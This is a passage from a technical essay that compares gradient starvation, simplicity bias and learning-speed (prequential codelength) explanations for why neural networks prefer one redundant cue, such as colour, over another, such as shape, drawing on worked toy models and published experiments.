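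So the order in which the network learns the features cannot affect the result. Suppose, in the example with $s_1=6$, that training uses a step size a thousand times smaller for feature 1 than for feature 2. The network then learns feature 2 first, and its response settles near 0.200. As feature 1 grows later, the fading factors shrink, and weight decay pulls the response to feature 2 back down to 0.155, the same starved value it reaches with equal step sizes.

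In the verbal explanation, then, colour wins because the network learned it first, whereas in the theorem a feature wins because it is strong, and would win even if the network learned it last. Strength normally affects both learning speed and the optimum, so the two claims are easy to confuse. The web page accompanying *Gradient Starvation* describes the usual notions of a feature and its learning speed as "rather vague", and the formal treatment replaces speed with strength. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* notes that *Gradient Starvation* does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

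This makes the theorem resemble the complexity account in one respect, because the strengths are fixed before training starts and determine how large a penalty each response incurs. But the strengths don't measure how complicated a rule is. In the pale-digit experiment, for instance, colour loses strength, so the theorem gives a reason to expect less reliance on colour, while the complexity account does not. A switch to shape would support the theorem without showing that the order of learning matters. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the order while keeping the strengths the same, for example by using separate step sizes.

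The argument requires both weight decay and training to convergence. If training stops early, the network has not reached the minimum, so the result depends on the path training took. If there is no weight decay and the classes are separable, the loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit, so Definition 2 has no optimum to refer to. The theory of maximum-margin solutions covers that case.

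Some later papers use "gradient starvation" to mean only a difference in learning speed. In *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), it means that training makes much slower progress in directions where the loss curves gently than in directions where it curves steeply. In the paper's quadratic model, the gradient in each direction depends only on the remaining distance to the minimum in that direction. Learning a steep direction therefore doesn't weaken the gradient in a gentle one, so the model has none of the competition that Definition 2 describes.

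### Singular directions are not cues

"Feature 1" and "feature 2" cannot stand for colour and shape when the two cues are redundant. The columns of $U$ are at right angles to each other, so multiplying any two columns entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. If feature 1 has a positive weight in every example, any other feature must have a negative weight in at least one. So at most one feature can agree with the label on all the training data, but in the coloured digits both colour and shape do. Theorem 2 has the same restriction, since feature 2 has weight $-\delta$ in example 1.

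In the two-cue model, the cues are redundant. Every training image contributes the same row to $J$, with 3 for colour and 1 for shape, so the decomposition finds a single feature that mixes the two in that ratio. The optimum with weight decay lies along that direction, and colour supplies 9 times as much of the margin as shape. Raising the colour input from 3 to 10 would cut shape's share of the margin from a tenth to about a hundredth. Definition 2 does not count this as starvation, because the definition requires two features and there is only one.

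The difference between cues and features is even clearer under squared error, where a network can rely almost entirely on one cue without any starvation between its features. Because $U$ acts as a rotation, the total squared error over the examples splits into a separate term for each response, and so does the weight-decay penalty. Each response then depends only on its own strength, so there is no starvation under Definition 2 in any dataset. The researchers conjecture that a lack of gradient starvation explains why some networks trained on squared error are more robust. But colour still dominated the two-cue model under squared error.

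*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes definitions based on the neural tangent kernel as mathematically precise but hard to interpret. An experimenter can see whether a digit is red, but would have to compute the decomposition for the particular network and training set to find out which singular direction redness belongs to, and it could belong to several.

### How far the linear regime reaches

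*Alternating Gradient Flows* also reports that theorists use "feature learning" to mean a change in the kernel during training. By that standard, the network in Theorem 2 learns no features. Training only changes how much the network uses directions that its random starting weights already provided. An ordinary image classifier builds new detectors in its hidden layers as it trains, and the researchers acknowledge that all their experiments were in that regime. They treat the experiments as evidence that the linear theory applies there too.

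With cross-entropy loss, a network needs an infinite logit to give a correct label a probability of 1, so weights that keep fitting the data keep growing. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that, without weight decay, the kernel of a fully connected or residual network then drifts away from its infinite-width value if training continues for long enough, however wide the network is. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values prevents the drift, and that the linear approximation then improves as the network gets wider. It also gives a formula for the optimum, which depends on the kernel, the training data, the size of the penalty and the network's initial output, but not on the path training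 takes to reach it.

These results support the theorem as stated, because it measures weights from their starting values, which makes its weight decay a penalty of this kind. Weight decay usually pulls weights towards zero instead. The theorem is even less closely tied to the experiments. In the coloured-digit experiment, the network with ordinary training had no weight decay, so its reliance on colour is not an instance of Theorem 2, though a similar mechanism may have produced it.

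### When starvation might help

The researchers think gradient starvation can help. If the training and test data share the same dominant feature, a network that ignores weaker features has fewer ways to overfit, meaning to learn accidents of the training set that don't recur. They conjecture that gradient starvation partly explains why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. They say it does harm when the training and test data don't share the dominant feature. Their example is a book of chess positions in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, and training then does little to teach it chess. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network never learns chess.

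The evidence for the protective role is thin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the 2021 paper's own penalty against starvation (spectral decoupling) left accuracy on ordinary test images almost unchanged, at 92.9% compared with 92.8%. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* reports a case where relying on a dominant feature seems to hurt even on test data of the same kind as the training data. The task was to classify images of 40 types of ground surface, such as grass or leaves. Removing the lowest-frequency component from every image, in effect the average brightness of each colour channel, raised average accuracy over six training configurations from 69.0% to 76.0%. The paper concludes that the coarse components had starved the fine detail, which predicted the surface better.

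That explanation is plausible but not established. They did not track gradients, and removing a misleading part of the input could help a classifier for other reasons. The effect also depends on the data. The same treatment improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points, probably because coarse components carry the overall shapes of objects, which are useful there.

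## The case for a fixed complexity ranking

Unlike the 2021 theorem, the complexity account starts from the rule. It needs a way to tell which of two rules is simpler, and a reason training should lead to the simpler one.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The *description length* of a rule is the number of bits needed to specify it in a given code. Consider the rules that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have $2^7=128$ combinations, so a list of 128 answers can specify any rule in 128 bits. Some rules have much shorter descriptions, such as "copy the first input", but a rule whose answers came from 128 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list. Of the $2^{128}$ possible rules (about $3.4\times10^{38}$), fewer than $2^{20}$ (about a million) can have a description under 20 bits.

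The result depends on the code used to describe the rule. "Answer yes if an odd number of inputs are yes" takes one line in most programming languages, but an expression for the same rule that uses only AND, OR and NOT has to mention its inputs at least 49 times. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, here the list of answers. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a constant that is the same for every object, but for two short rules that constant can be larger than the difference between their complexities. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. A common one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which borrows an idea from file compression and counts the new patterns that appear when reading the list from start to finish.

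### Random weights and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis connected complexity to neural networks through what they call the *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings compute the same function. If one draws the weights at random, the probability $P(f)$ of getting the function $f$ is the share of the weight space that computes it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound from algorithmic information theory:

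$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the upper bound on $P(f)$ by the same factor.

Under the bound, complex functions cannot take up much of the weight space, but a simple function can still be rare. The paper acknowledges that the bound does not prove that a network is biased, since it only limits the form a bias can take. The researchers therefore measured the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Extrapolating from the counts, they estimate that the most likely function is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the least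 likely. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. Using a different measure of complexity, they found a similar correlation between simplicity and probability in a convolutional network that assigned labels to 1,000 photographs.

A correlation of this kind does not show that the bias makes networks accurate. Testing that requires changing the bias. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using networks with the tanh activation function, where a wider spread of random starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 1 did much better than networks with a spread of 8. For comparison, functions picked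 uniformly at random from the $2^{64}$ that fit the training data did no better than chance on the test.

The network with a spread of 8 is still heavily biased toward simple functions, and its simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. It does badly because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, and the probability of each function falls too slowly to cancel that growth, so random weights mostly produce complex functions. At a spread of 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$, which does cancel the growth, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often.

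Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds. In the squared-parameter model, the starting size decided whether colour took nearly everything or only nine tenths. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from training rather than from the weight space. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by predicting the complexity of the trained networks' functions without using any information about the course of training. They multiplied two quantities, the probability of each complexity under random weights and how well functions of that complexity fit the data. The prediction matched the main trends at both spreads. An earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), also reports lower accuracy at wider spreads on handwritten digits and small photographs, where the researchers could not calculate the second quantity.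 They add that gradient descent may contribute useful biases.

### Two rules that fit the same data

None of these experiments has redundant cues, but the argument extends to them easily. Suppose one draws weights at random and keeps only those that label every training image correctly. The colour rule and the shape rule both pass this filter, so the probability of ending with one or the other depends only on how common each was beforehand:

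$$\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{training data})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{training data})}=\frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})}.$$

If $P(f)$ falls as $2^{-K}$, a rule that is ten bits simpler is $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely. Adding another million red low digits and green high digits would not change this ratio. The formula doesn't depend on the order of learning either, so the ranking is completely fixed.

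Applying the formula to an ordinary network requires assuming that gradient descent finds each function about as often as random drawing would. Valle Pérez and colleagues make this assumption informally, writing that gradient descent "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly".

### Four equally valid cues

Scimeca and colleagues used this argument to explain why colour dominated in their images of simple figures. They tested three network designs: a feedforward network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer; ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network; and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After colour, ResNet20 relied most on scale, then shape, then orientation.

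They repeated the experiment on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on matched images, which suggests that the networks also used some unlabelled cue.

The researchers looked for the cause in the weight space. They trained a separate ResNet20 for each cue, using images in which only that cue predicted the label, and then examined the region around each set of trained weights in three ways.

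- They moved the weights in random directions and recorded the loss. It rose gently around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution.
- They displaced the weights by a random amount, retrained the network for 50 passes through the data, and checked whether it still followed the same cue. Colour solutions survived the largest displacements. Networks that started near the solutions for the other cues gradually became colour networks as the displacement grew.
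- They connected pairs of solutions by curves through the weight space along which the loss on matched images stayed near zero. The dominant cue usually switched once, and abruptly. On the curve from colour to orientation, colour dominated until close to the orientation end.

They estimated each cue's complexity by shrinking ResNet20 until it could no longer learn the cue's labels to within 1% error on the training set. The smallest network that succeeded had about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough.

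This complexity order exactly matches the order of cues in ResNet20, which would happen by chance once in 24 times with four cues. The other measurements match less well. Ranking the cues by how much displacement a solution survived gives colour, shape, scale, orientation, which swaps scale and shape. On the faces, the loss rose more steeply around the gender solution than around the age solution, although the networks relied more on gender than on age.

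Two of the measurements also depend on training. The displacement test shows where gradient descent goes from a given starting point, and it may go to colour because it learns colour fastest. In the smallest-network test, a small network can fail on a cue either because no setting of its weights would work or because training doesn't find one in time. Every network the researchers tried failed on orientation, but that experiment doesn't show which of these was the reason. The researchers also never changed a cue's learning speed while keeping its rule the same, so their results don't show whether learning speed or complexity mattered.

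### A simple cue that predicts less well

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used a measure of complexity that they could build into the data, the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows. A linear cue is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so it needs one threshold. In a "slab" cue, the two classes occupy alternating bands along the number line, so five bands need four thresholds.

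One dataset had one linear cue and 49 five-band cues, each of which predicted every label. The researchers scored trained networks by how well their outputs ranked one class above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomised the linear cue, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised all 49 banded cues at once. The result was the same with 249 banded cues. Networks trained without the linear cue learned the banded cues to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the bands were not too hard to learn.

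They also pasted a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% when given only the photographs. The researchers treated the digits as the simple cue by analogy, without counting boundary pieces. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, networks do respond to the photographs, if the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the network are taken as its most important features. Both findings could hold if the networks represent the photographs but give them almost no weight in the output. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an intermediate case, in which the simple features predicted the label only in some subgroups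 of the data and the networks still made some use of the complex ones.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the simple, linear cue to 95%, while each of the other cues, with seven bands, was always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes still scored only 94.0% to 94.9% on new data, and fell to chance when the researchers randomised the linear cue. Each score came from the best settings in a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Networks trained without the linear cue reached 100%.

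A simple version of gradient starvation does not easily explain this result, because the linear rule gets one example in twenty wrong, and such examples keep the gradient large, as in Chou and Hoang's lists of numbers. The complexity account does not easily explain it either. The networks labelled 98.4% to 99.9% of the training data correctly, so they had memorised most of the examples that the linear rule got wrong. A linear rule plus a long list of exceptions takes more bits to describe than six thresholds, unless the training set is very small. The networks therefore did not find the shortest description of the data. The complexity ranking might apply only to single cues and not to everything the network computes, but the weight-space argument is about whole functions. Learning speed explains the result more easily. The network learns the linear cue early, and memorising the leftover examples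 from 50 input numbers may then take fewer steps than finding the bands.

The paper also proves a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear cue, one three-band cue and many noise inputs. With $d$ inputs, the weights on the linear cue end up larger than the weights on the banded cue by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms, and the banded weights stay close to their starting values. Shah and colleagues present this as a proof of simplicity bias. The theorem describes the weights after a fixed number of training steps, so it also fits an explanation based on learning speed. A linear cue correlates with the label from the start. With three bands, one class is in the middle and the other at both ends, so if the ends are equally common, the cue has the same average for both classes and provides little gradient early in training. The theorem also uses the hinge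 loss, whose gradient is exactly zero for any example with a margin of at least 1, so the banded cue gets no gradient once the linear cue has brought every example to that margin.

### Networks found without gradient descent

Better evidence against the speed explanation comes from networks not trained by gradient descent, since they do not learn one cue before another. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), from the same group as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated how often ordinary training arrives at each function that fits the training data. It compared this with the probability of getting the same function from weights drawn at random and kept only if they fit the data. The two were strongly correlated across several standard networks and datasets. The paper concludes that gradient descent "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias", though it does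 cause smaller deviations.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss landscapes are all you need*, tested this more directly with a "guess-and-check" optimizer, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one labels every training example correctly. The chance of success shrinks quickly as the training set grows, so the method is practical only for small training sets. With few examples, they found that networks from gradient-free methods were about as accurate on test data as networks trained by gradient descent. Random drawing rarely finds weights that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Such weights do exist, and the researchers produced some by training small networks with a "poisoned" loss that rewarded wrong answers on five test examples.

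*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes that paper's title, because the result persists when squared error replaces cross-entropy but disappears when an "unbiased learner" architecture replaces the standard network. On this reading, the bias comes from how a network's architecture maps weights to functions. This supports the complexity account, because the architecture is the same whichever cue the network learns first.

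These studies compare accuracy on new data of the same kind, or the probability of functions that fit the data, but not the choice between redundant cues. Their definition of a function can even hide that choice. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels on the training and test inputs. If every low digit in the test set is red, as in the training set, then a network that follows colour and a network that follows shape count as one function. Guess-and-check could settle the question of cue choice for a small training set of coloured digits if the test set included some red 7s.

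### What parameter volume depends on

In the two-cue model, one can work out the result of guess-and-check by hand. Draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, and keep them if the output for a high digit, $3w_1+w_2$, is positive. On an image with colour +3 and shape −1, the model follows colour if $3w_1-w_2$ is also positive. Every direction in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is equally likely, so the share of kept weights that follow colour is $1-\theta/180°$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. That angle is 36.9°, which gives 80%. Changing the size of the colour input changes the answer:

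| Colour input | Shape input | Share of fitting weights that follow colour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% |

Starvation cannot produce the 80% because there are no gradients, and complexity cannot because the two rules are equally short. The share of the weight space depends on the size of the input, which also determines learning speed. Gradient descent from zero weights leads to the same preference on every conflicting image, for colour in the first row and for shape in the last.

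In the pale-digit experiment, the rule "reddish means low" stays equally simple, but its share of the weight space in the model shrinks. This weakens the link between the weight-space argument and a fixed ranking. The bound allows the change because it limits only the maximum probability at each level of complexity, so two equally complex functions can have very different probabilities. If weight-space volume decides between the cues, making the colour paler should push the network towards shape, as the starvation explanation also predicts. If complexity decides in some other way, supporters of the complexity explanation have to identify how.

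In the two-weight model, changing the colour's vividness moved the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of colour to about 2 to 1 against, whereas a ten-bit difference in complexity would give odds of a thousand to one. If the two effects have similar relative sizes in deep networks, paleness would matter only when two rules are nearly equal in complexity, and a fixed complexity ranking would otherwise hold. We can't tell from such a small model whether they do.

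Volume could also explain why some rules are learned quickly. A function that occupies a large region of the weight space is likely to lie near most starting points, so gradient descent would need fewer steps to reach it. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the size of these regions to strongly affect which functions gradient descent finds. Colour's large volume would then take effect by giving it an early lead, and the correlations that Scimeca and colleagues found between complexity, flatness and cue order would look the same on either account.

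A further objection is that each study has its own measure of complexity:

| Study | Measure |
|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard and colleagues | Lempel-Ziv complexity of the list of answers; for photographs, the density of decision boundaries |
| Shah and colleagues | Number of straight pieces in the decision boundary |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Size of the smallest ResNet20 that learns the labels |

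Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several complexity measures correlate but differ in which regularities they pick up, and they regard the best choice as an open question. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on artificial datasets where features are easy to define. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, show that a popular measure, how much a network's output changes as its input changes, can rate a simple function as complex if its outputs are large. When they smoothed the activation functions of an image model, which should make it simpler, this measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, the model's sensitivity to coarse image detail divided by its sensitivity to fine detail,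 rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

There are many complexity measures, so a researcher who already knows which cue a network relies on can usually find one that ranks that cue as simplest. The complexity account makes a risky prediction only when the researcher chooses the measure before training and applies it to cues that other measures would rank differently. Marty and colleagues chose prequential codelength, the number of bits needed to encode the labels in sequence using a model trained on the earlier ones. This measure itself depends on how well a model learns from the data.

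## Whether learning speed is itself a measure of complexity

A third view holds that learning speed and complexity are the same explanation, because a simple rule is one that a network learns quickly. The argument for this view relies on *prequential codelength*, the measure Marty and colleagues chose.

### From a codelength to a learning curve

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of some images to a receiver who already has the images. If both have a model that gives the correct label a probability $p$, a standard code can transmit that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits. An untrained two-way classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, so each label takes one bit. A trained classifier reduces the number of bits per label, but the receiver needs the classifier too, and sending its weights would take far more bits than it saves. Blier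 and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, note that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending all the CIFAR-10 training labels without a model.

The prequential code avoids sending any weights. The sender and receiver agree on a network design, its starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first few labels at one bit each, and both sides train a network on them. The sender uses that network to encode the next labels, both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats. Both sides run the same computation, so they always have the same network. Blier and Ollivier used this method to encode the 60,000 training labels of a handwritten-digit dataset in about 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 bits without a model.

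Let $\ell_i$ be the loss in bits on example $i$, using the network trained on the examples before it, and let $\ell_*$ be the average loss once the network has learned all it can. The codelength for $N$ labels is then

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-\ell_*)}_{\text{excess}} + N\ell_* .$$

The last term is the code length of the labels if the receiver had the trained network from the start. The excess is the extra code length needed because the network is still learning, and Marty and colleagues use it as the description length of the rule. On a plot of the loss against the number of training examples, the excess is the area between the curve and its final level. A rule is therefore "simple" if the network needs few examples to learn it.

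The table below shows this calculation for two cues with invented losses. The loss for both cues ends at 0.01 bits per label, and the two sides retrain after 10, 100 and 1,000 labels.

| Labels sent | Colour: loss per label | Colour: excess bits | Shape: loss per label | Shape: excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 1.00 | 9.9 |
| 11–100 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.81 | 72.0 |
| 101–1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.31 | 270.0 |
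| 1,001–10,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 | 450.0 |
| Total | | 18.9 | | 801.9 |

By this measure, the shape rule is about 42 times as complex as the colour rule, although the calculation does not use the content of either rule.

The excess may not describe the rule, because every bit of the message encodes a label. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call reading the excess as a description of the rule heuristic, and prove a more precise version. They show that, on average, the excess is at least the description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly, but doesn't memorise them so thoroughly that the weights reveal the labels. The code for the weights is based on how often the same training algorithm would produce them, so even this description length measures complexity relative to a particular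 learner.

Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.92 between the excess and the gap between training and test loss, across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Part of this correlation comes from how they calculate the excess. They add up losses on examples the network has not yet trained on and subtract the final training loss, so the excess is also a kind of gap between losses on new data and training data.

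### Predicting when a network changes cue

Marty and colleagues used the codelength to predict which cue a network would rely on. The network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and they coloured each digit using one of two opposite schemes. If one scheme is more common, colour predicts the label fairly well. A watermark, a pattern in the last column of pixels, shows which scheme applies to an image. A network that has memorised the patterns can combine watermark and colour to get every label right.

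Their theory assumes that a network trained on $N$ examples uses the rule with the smallest total cost

$$C + N\ell,$$

where $C$ is the rule's excess and $\ell$ is its loss per label on the actual task. With few examples, $C$ matters most and the cheap rule wins. As $N$ grows, the more accurate rule becomes worth its cost. To estimate $C$ for a cue, they trained networks on images in which only that cue was related to the label. Each point on a learning curve required training a new network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, until its loss stopped improving. They then trained networks of the same design on images with all the cues and recorded the dataset size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

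In one experiment, colour was right 75% of the time and shape was always right. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many. In another, the two colour schemes were equally common, and random label errors limited shape to 85%. Networks relied on shape at smaller dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones, and the switch came at a larger size when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks changed cue gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because each candidate rule uses only one cue.

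This is an impressive result, but the prediction depends less on compression than it seems to. Marty and colleagues include partly trained networks among the candidates. A network trained on $t$ examples has an excess of $C(t)=\int_0^t \ell(n)\,dn - t\,\ell(t)$. If its loss on the actual task is also $\ell(t)$, its total cost for $N$ labels changes with $t$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl[C(t)+N\ell(t)\bigr]=(N-t)\,\ell'(t).$$

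The loss falls as $t$ grows, so the total is smallest at $t=N$, where it equals $\int_0^N \ell(n)\,dn$. The predicted cue is therefore the one whose single-cue network accumulates the least loss over the first $N$ examples. The prediction requires only a learning curve for each cue.

Suppose colour in the table above were right only 75% of the time, and its network had the lowest loss possible for such a cue, 0.81 bits per label, from the first label. After 100 labels, the total loss would be 81 bits for colour and 83 for shape. After 1,000, it would be 811 and 362. The predicted switch from colour to shape therefore comes just after 100 labels, whereas counting only fully trained networks would put it at about 1,000.

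The prediction is not circular, because the curves come from networks that learned one cue at a time and the test uses networks that saw all the cues together. But it measures complexity by how quickly, in examples, a network learns each cue, so someone who believes that learning speed decides the choice of cue could use the same curves to make the same prediction. Redundant cues can't distinguish the two explanations either. If both cues reach the same final loss and colour has the lower loss until then, colour has the smaller total loss at every dataset size, and the theory predicts no switch. The switches that Marty and colleagues observed required one cue to be less reliable than the other, which is also when gradient starvation is weakest.

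### Why simpler rules can take fewer steps

Marty and colleagues count examples, while the starvation explanation is about training steps. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares learning speed on fixed data with a complexity measure that does not involve a network. The data are four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle), each labelled with two binary digits, so there are $4^4=256$ ways to assign the labels. Ren trained the same network on each assignment, from the same starting weights, and measured speed by the area under the training-loss curve. To measure complexity, he wrote each assignment as a small set of rules and computed their length in bits with a Huffman code, which gives shorter strings to more frequent symbols.

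Assignments with shorter descriptions were usually learned faster, with a correlation of about 0.65 in the main setting. The four assignments that gave every object the same label were learned fastest. Among those that gave each object its own label, the fastest were generally the eight in which one digit stands for colour and the other for shape.

Ren explains this by adding up the "forces" that examples exert on each other. A training step on one example also changes the network's output on others. The change depends on how wrong the network still is on the first example, as with the factor $1-p$, and on how similarly it treats the two examples, as measured by the neural tangent kernel. If learning "blue box" pushes the output for "blue circle" in the right direction, the network needs fewer steps.

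A simplified calculation shows why this favours simple rules. Let the similarity of two objects be the number of attributes they share, and consider one digit of the label for the blue box. At the start of training, the network is equally wrong about every object. Each object then pushes the blue box's digit by an amount equal to its similarity to the blue box. The push is positive if the two objects have the same correct digit and negative if they don't.

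| Rule for the digit | Blue box | Blue circle | Red box | Red circle | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every object | +2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| Depends on colour | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Same for blue box and red circle, different for the others | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A linear model could not learn the third rule. A network with hidden layers can, because the similarity it computes between two examples is not a simple count of their shared attributes. However, learning one of the rule's examples helps less with learning the others.

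This makes it plausible that simple rules are learned faster, but simplicity and speed are still different things. In twelve settings with fully connected networks, Ren found that simpler assignments were learned faster, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69. For a small convolutional network on images, the correlation was 0.67 under plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, but it disappeared with squared error. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy it was −0.51, so the network learned the more complex assignments faster. He attributes these exceptions to biases in particular network designs and optimisers and leaves them for later work. Such a reversal is much harder to detect if complexity is measured from the network's own learning curve.

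Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a reason for complexity to increase during training. They measure a function's complexity by the number of units a given architecture needs to compute it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They prove that every zero-gradient solution of a narrow network has a counterpart in a wider one that computes the same function. In the wider network, such a solution can be a *saddle*, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. A network that starts with very small weights can therefore pass close to the best one-unit solution, slow down there, then move towards the best two-unit solution, and so on. The loss falls in steps separated by flat stretches.

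For redundant cues, this implies that learning can stop early. If one unit is enough for the colour rule, and that rule fits every label, no error remains to make the network use a second unit for shape. But if shape also needs only one unit, the two rules are equally complex, and something else determines which is learned first. Two-layer linear networks learn the stronger pattern in the data first. By the time it has grown from a tiny starting size $\epsilon$ to ordinary size, a weaker pattern has reached only about $\epsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the stronger and weaker patterns. The squared-parameter model follows the same growth law. In simplified attention layers, the unit with the largest starting weights usually grows first, so the order depends on chance.

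Learning in stages is not universal either. Zhang and colleagues expect that networks with large random starting weights generally will not learn in stages, and that networks with the tanh activation function probably will not. A linear network with a single output has no intermediate stages because one unit is enough for any function it can compute. Their analysis of how the weights move covers only two-layer networks, although simulations of some deeper ones show similar stages. In the simulations, adding attention heads to a simplified attention layer made it learn in fewer steps but did not change how many heads the solution needed, so speed can change while complexity, as they define it, does not.

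### Where speed and complexity come apart

The third view depends on whether speed is measured in examples or in training steps. A linear classifier that sees only a colour number, $+a$ for high digits and $-a$ for low ones, needs just one labelled image to determine the sign of its weight. If training always continues until the classifier is 99% confident, the first label takes one bit to encode and each later label takes 0.0145 bits, whatever the value of $a$. A vivid colour and a faint one are therefore equally complex by prequential codelength. But the training time needed to reach that confidence is proportional to $1/a^2$. In the units used for the two-cue model, it is 11.4 for $a=3$ and 1,140 for $a=0.3$, so the faint colour takes a hundred times as many steps with the same number of examples.

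This result changes if training stops early. If training always ends at time 11.4, the classifier is only 61% confident with the faint colour, and each later label takes 0.71 bits to encode however many examples the classifier has seen. The faint colour then looks much worse on a learning curve plotted against examples. Marty and colleagues stopped training when three passes through the data failed to reduce the loss by at least 0.0005. That is reasonable for their cues, but if a cue were so faint that it produced only tiny improvements, the rule could stop training before the network had learned it.

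A cue can also need many examples but few training steps. With 50 watermark patterns for each colour scheme, a network has 100 patterns to memorise. If the patterns are equally common, it takes about 520 images on average for all of them to appear. Making the watermarks brighter, or training for longer on the same images, does not reduce this number.

The two speeds do coincide during a network's first pass through the data, when every step uses new examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, calculate the codelength in their measure from that pass. They add up the loss on each example just before the network first trains on it, then subtract the total loss the final network would have on the same number of new examples. The final network may have trained for many more passes. During the first pass, a curve plotted against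 steps is also plotted against examples, so the third view is close to true by definition for a network that stops there. This does not hold for ordinary image classifiers, which go through the same images many times.

Donoway and colleagues' definition also depends explicitly on the learner, since it includes the training algorithm and the starting weights. They want to know whether additional training brings out an ability a language model already has or teaches it a new one, so they need a measure relative to the learner. Marty and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining a network on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn afterwards. Pretraining can therefore make the shape rule "simpler" by this measure without changing the rule itself.

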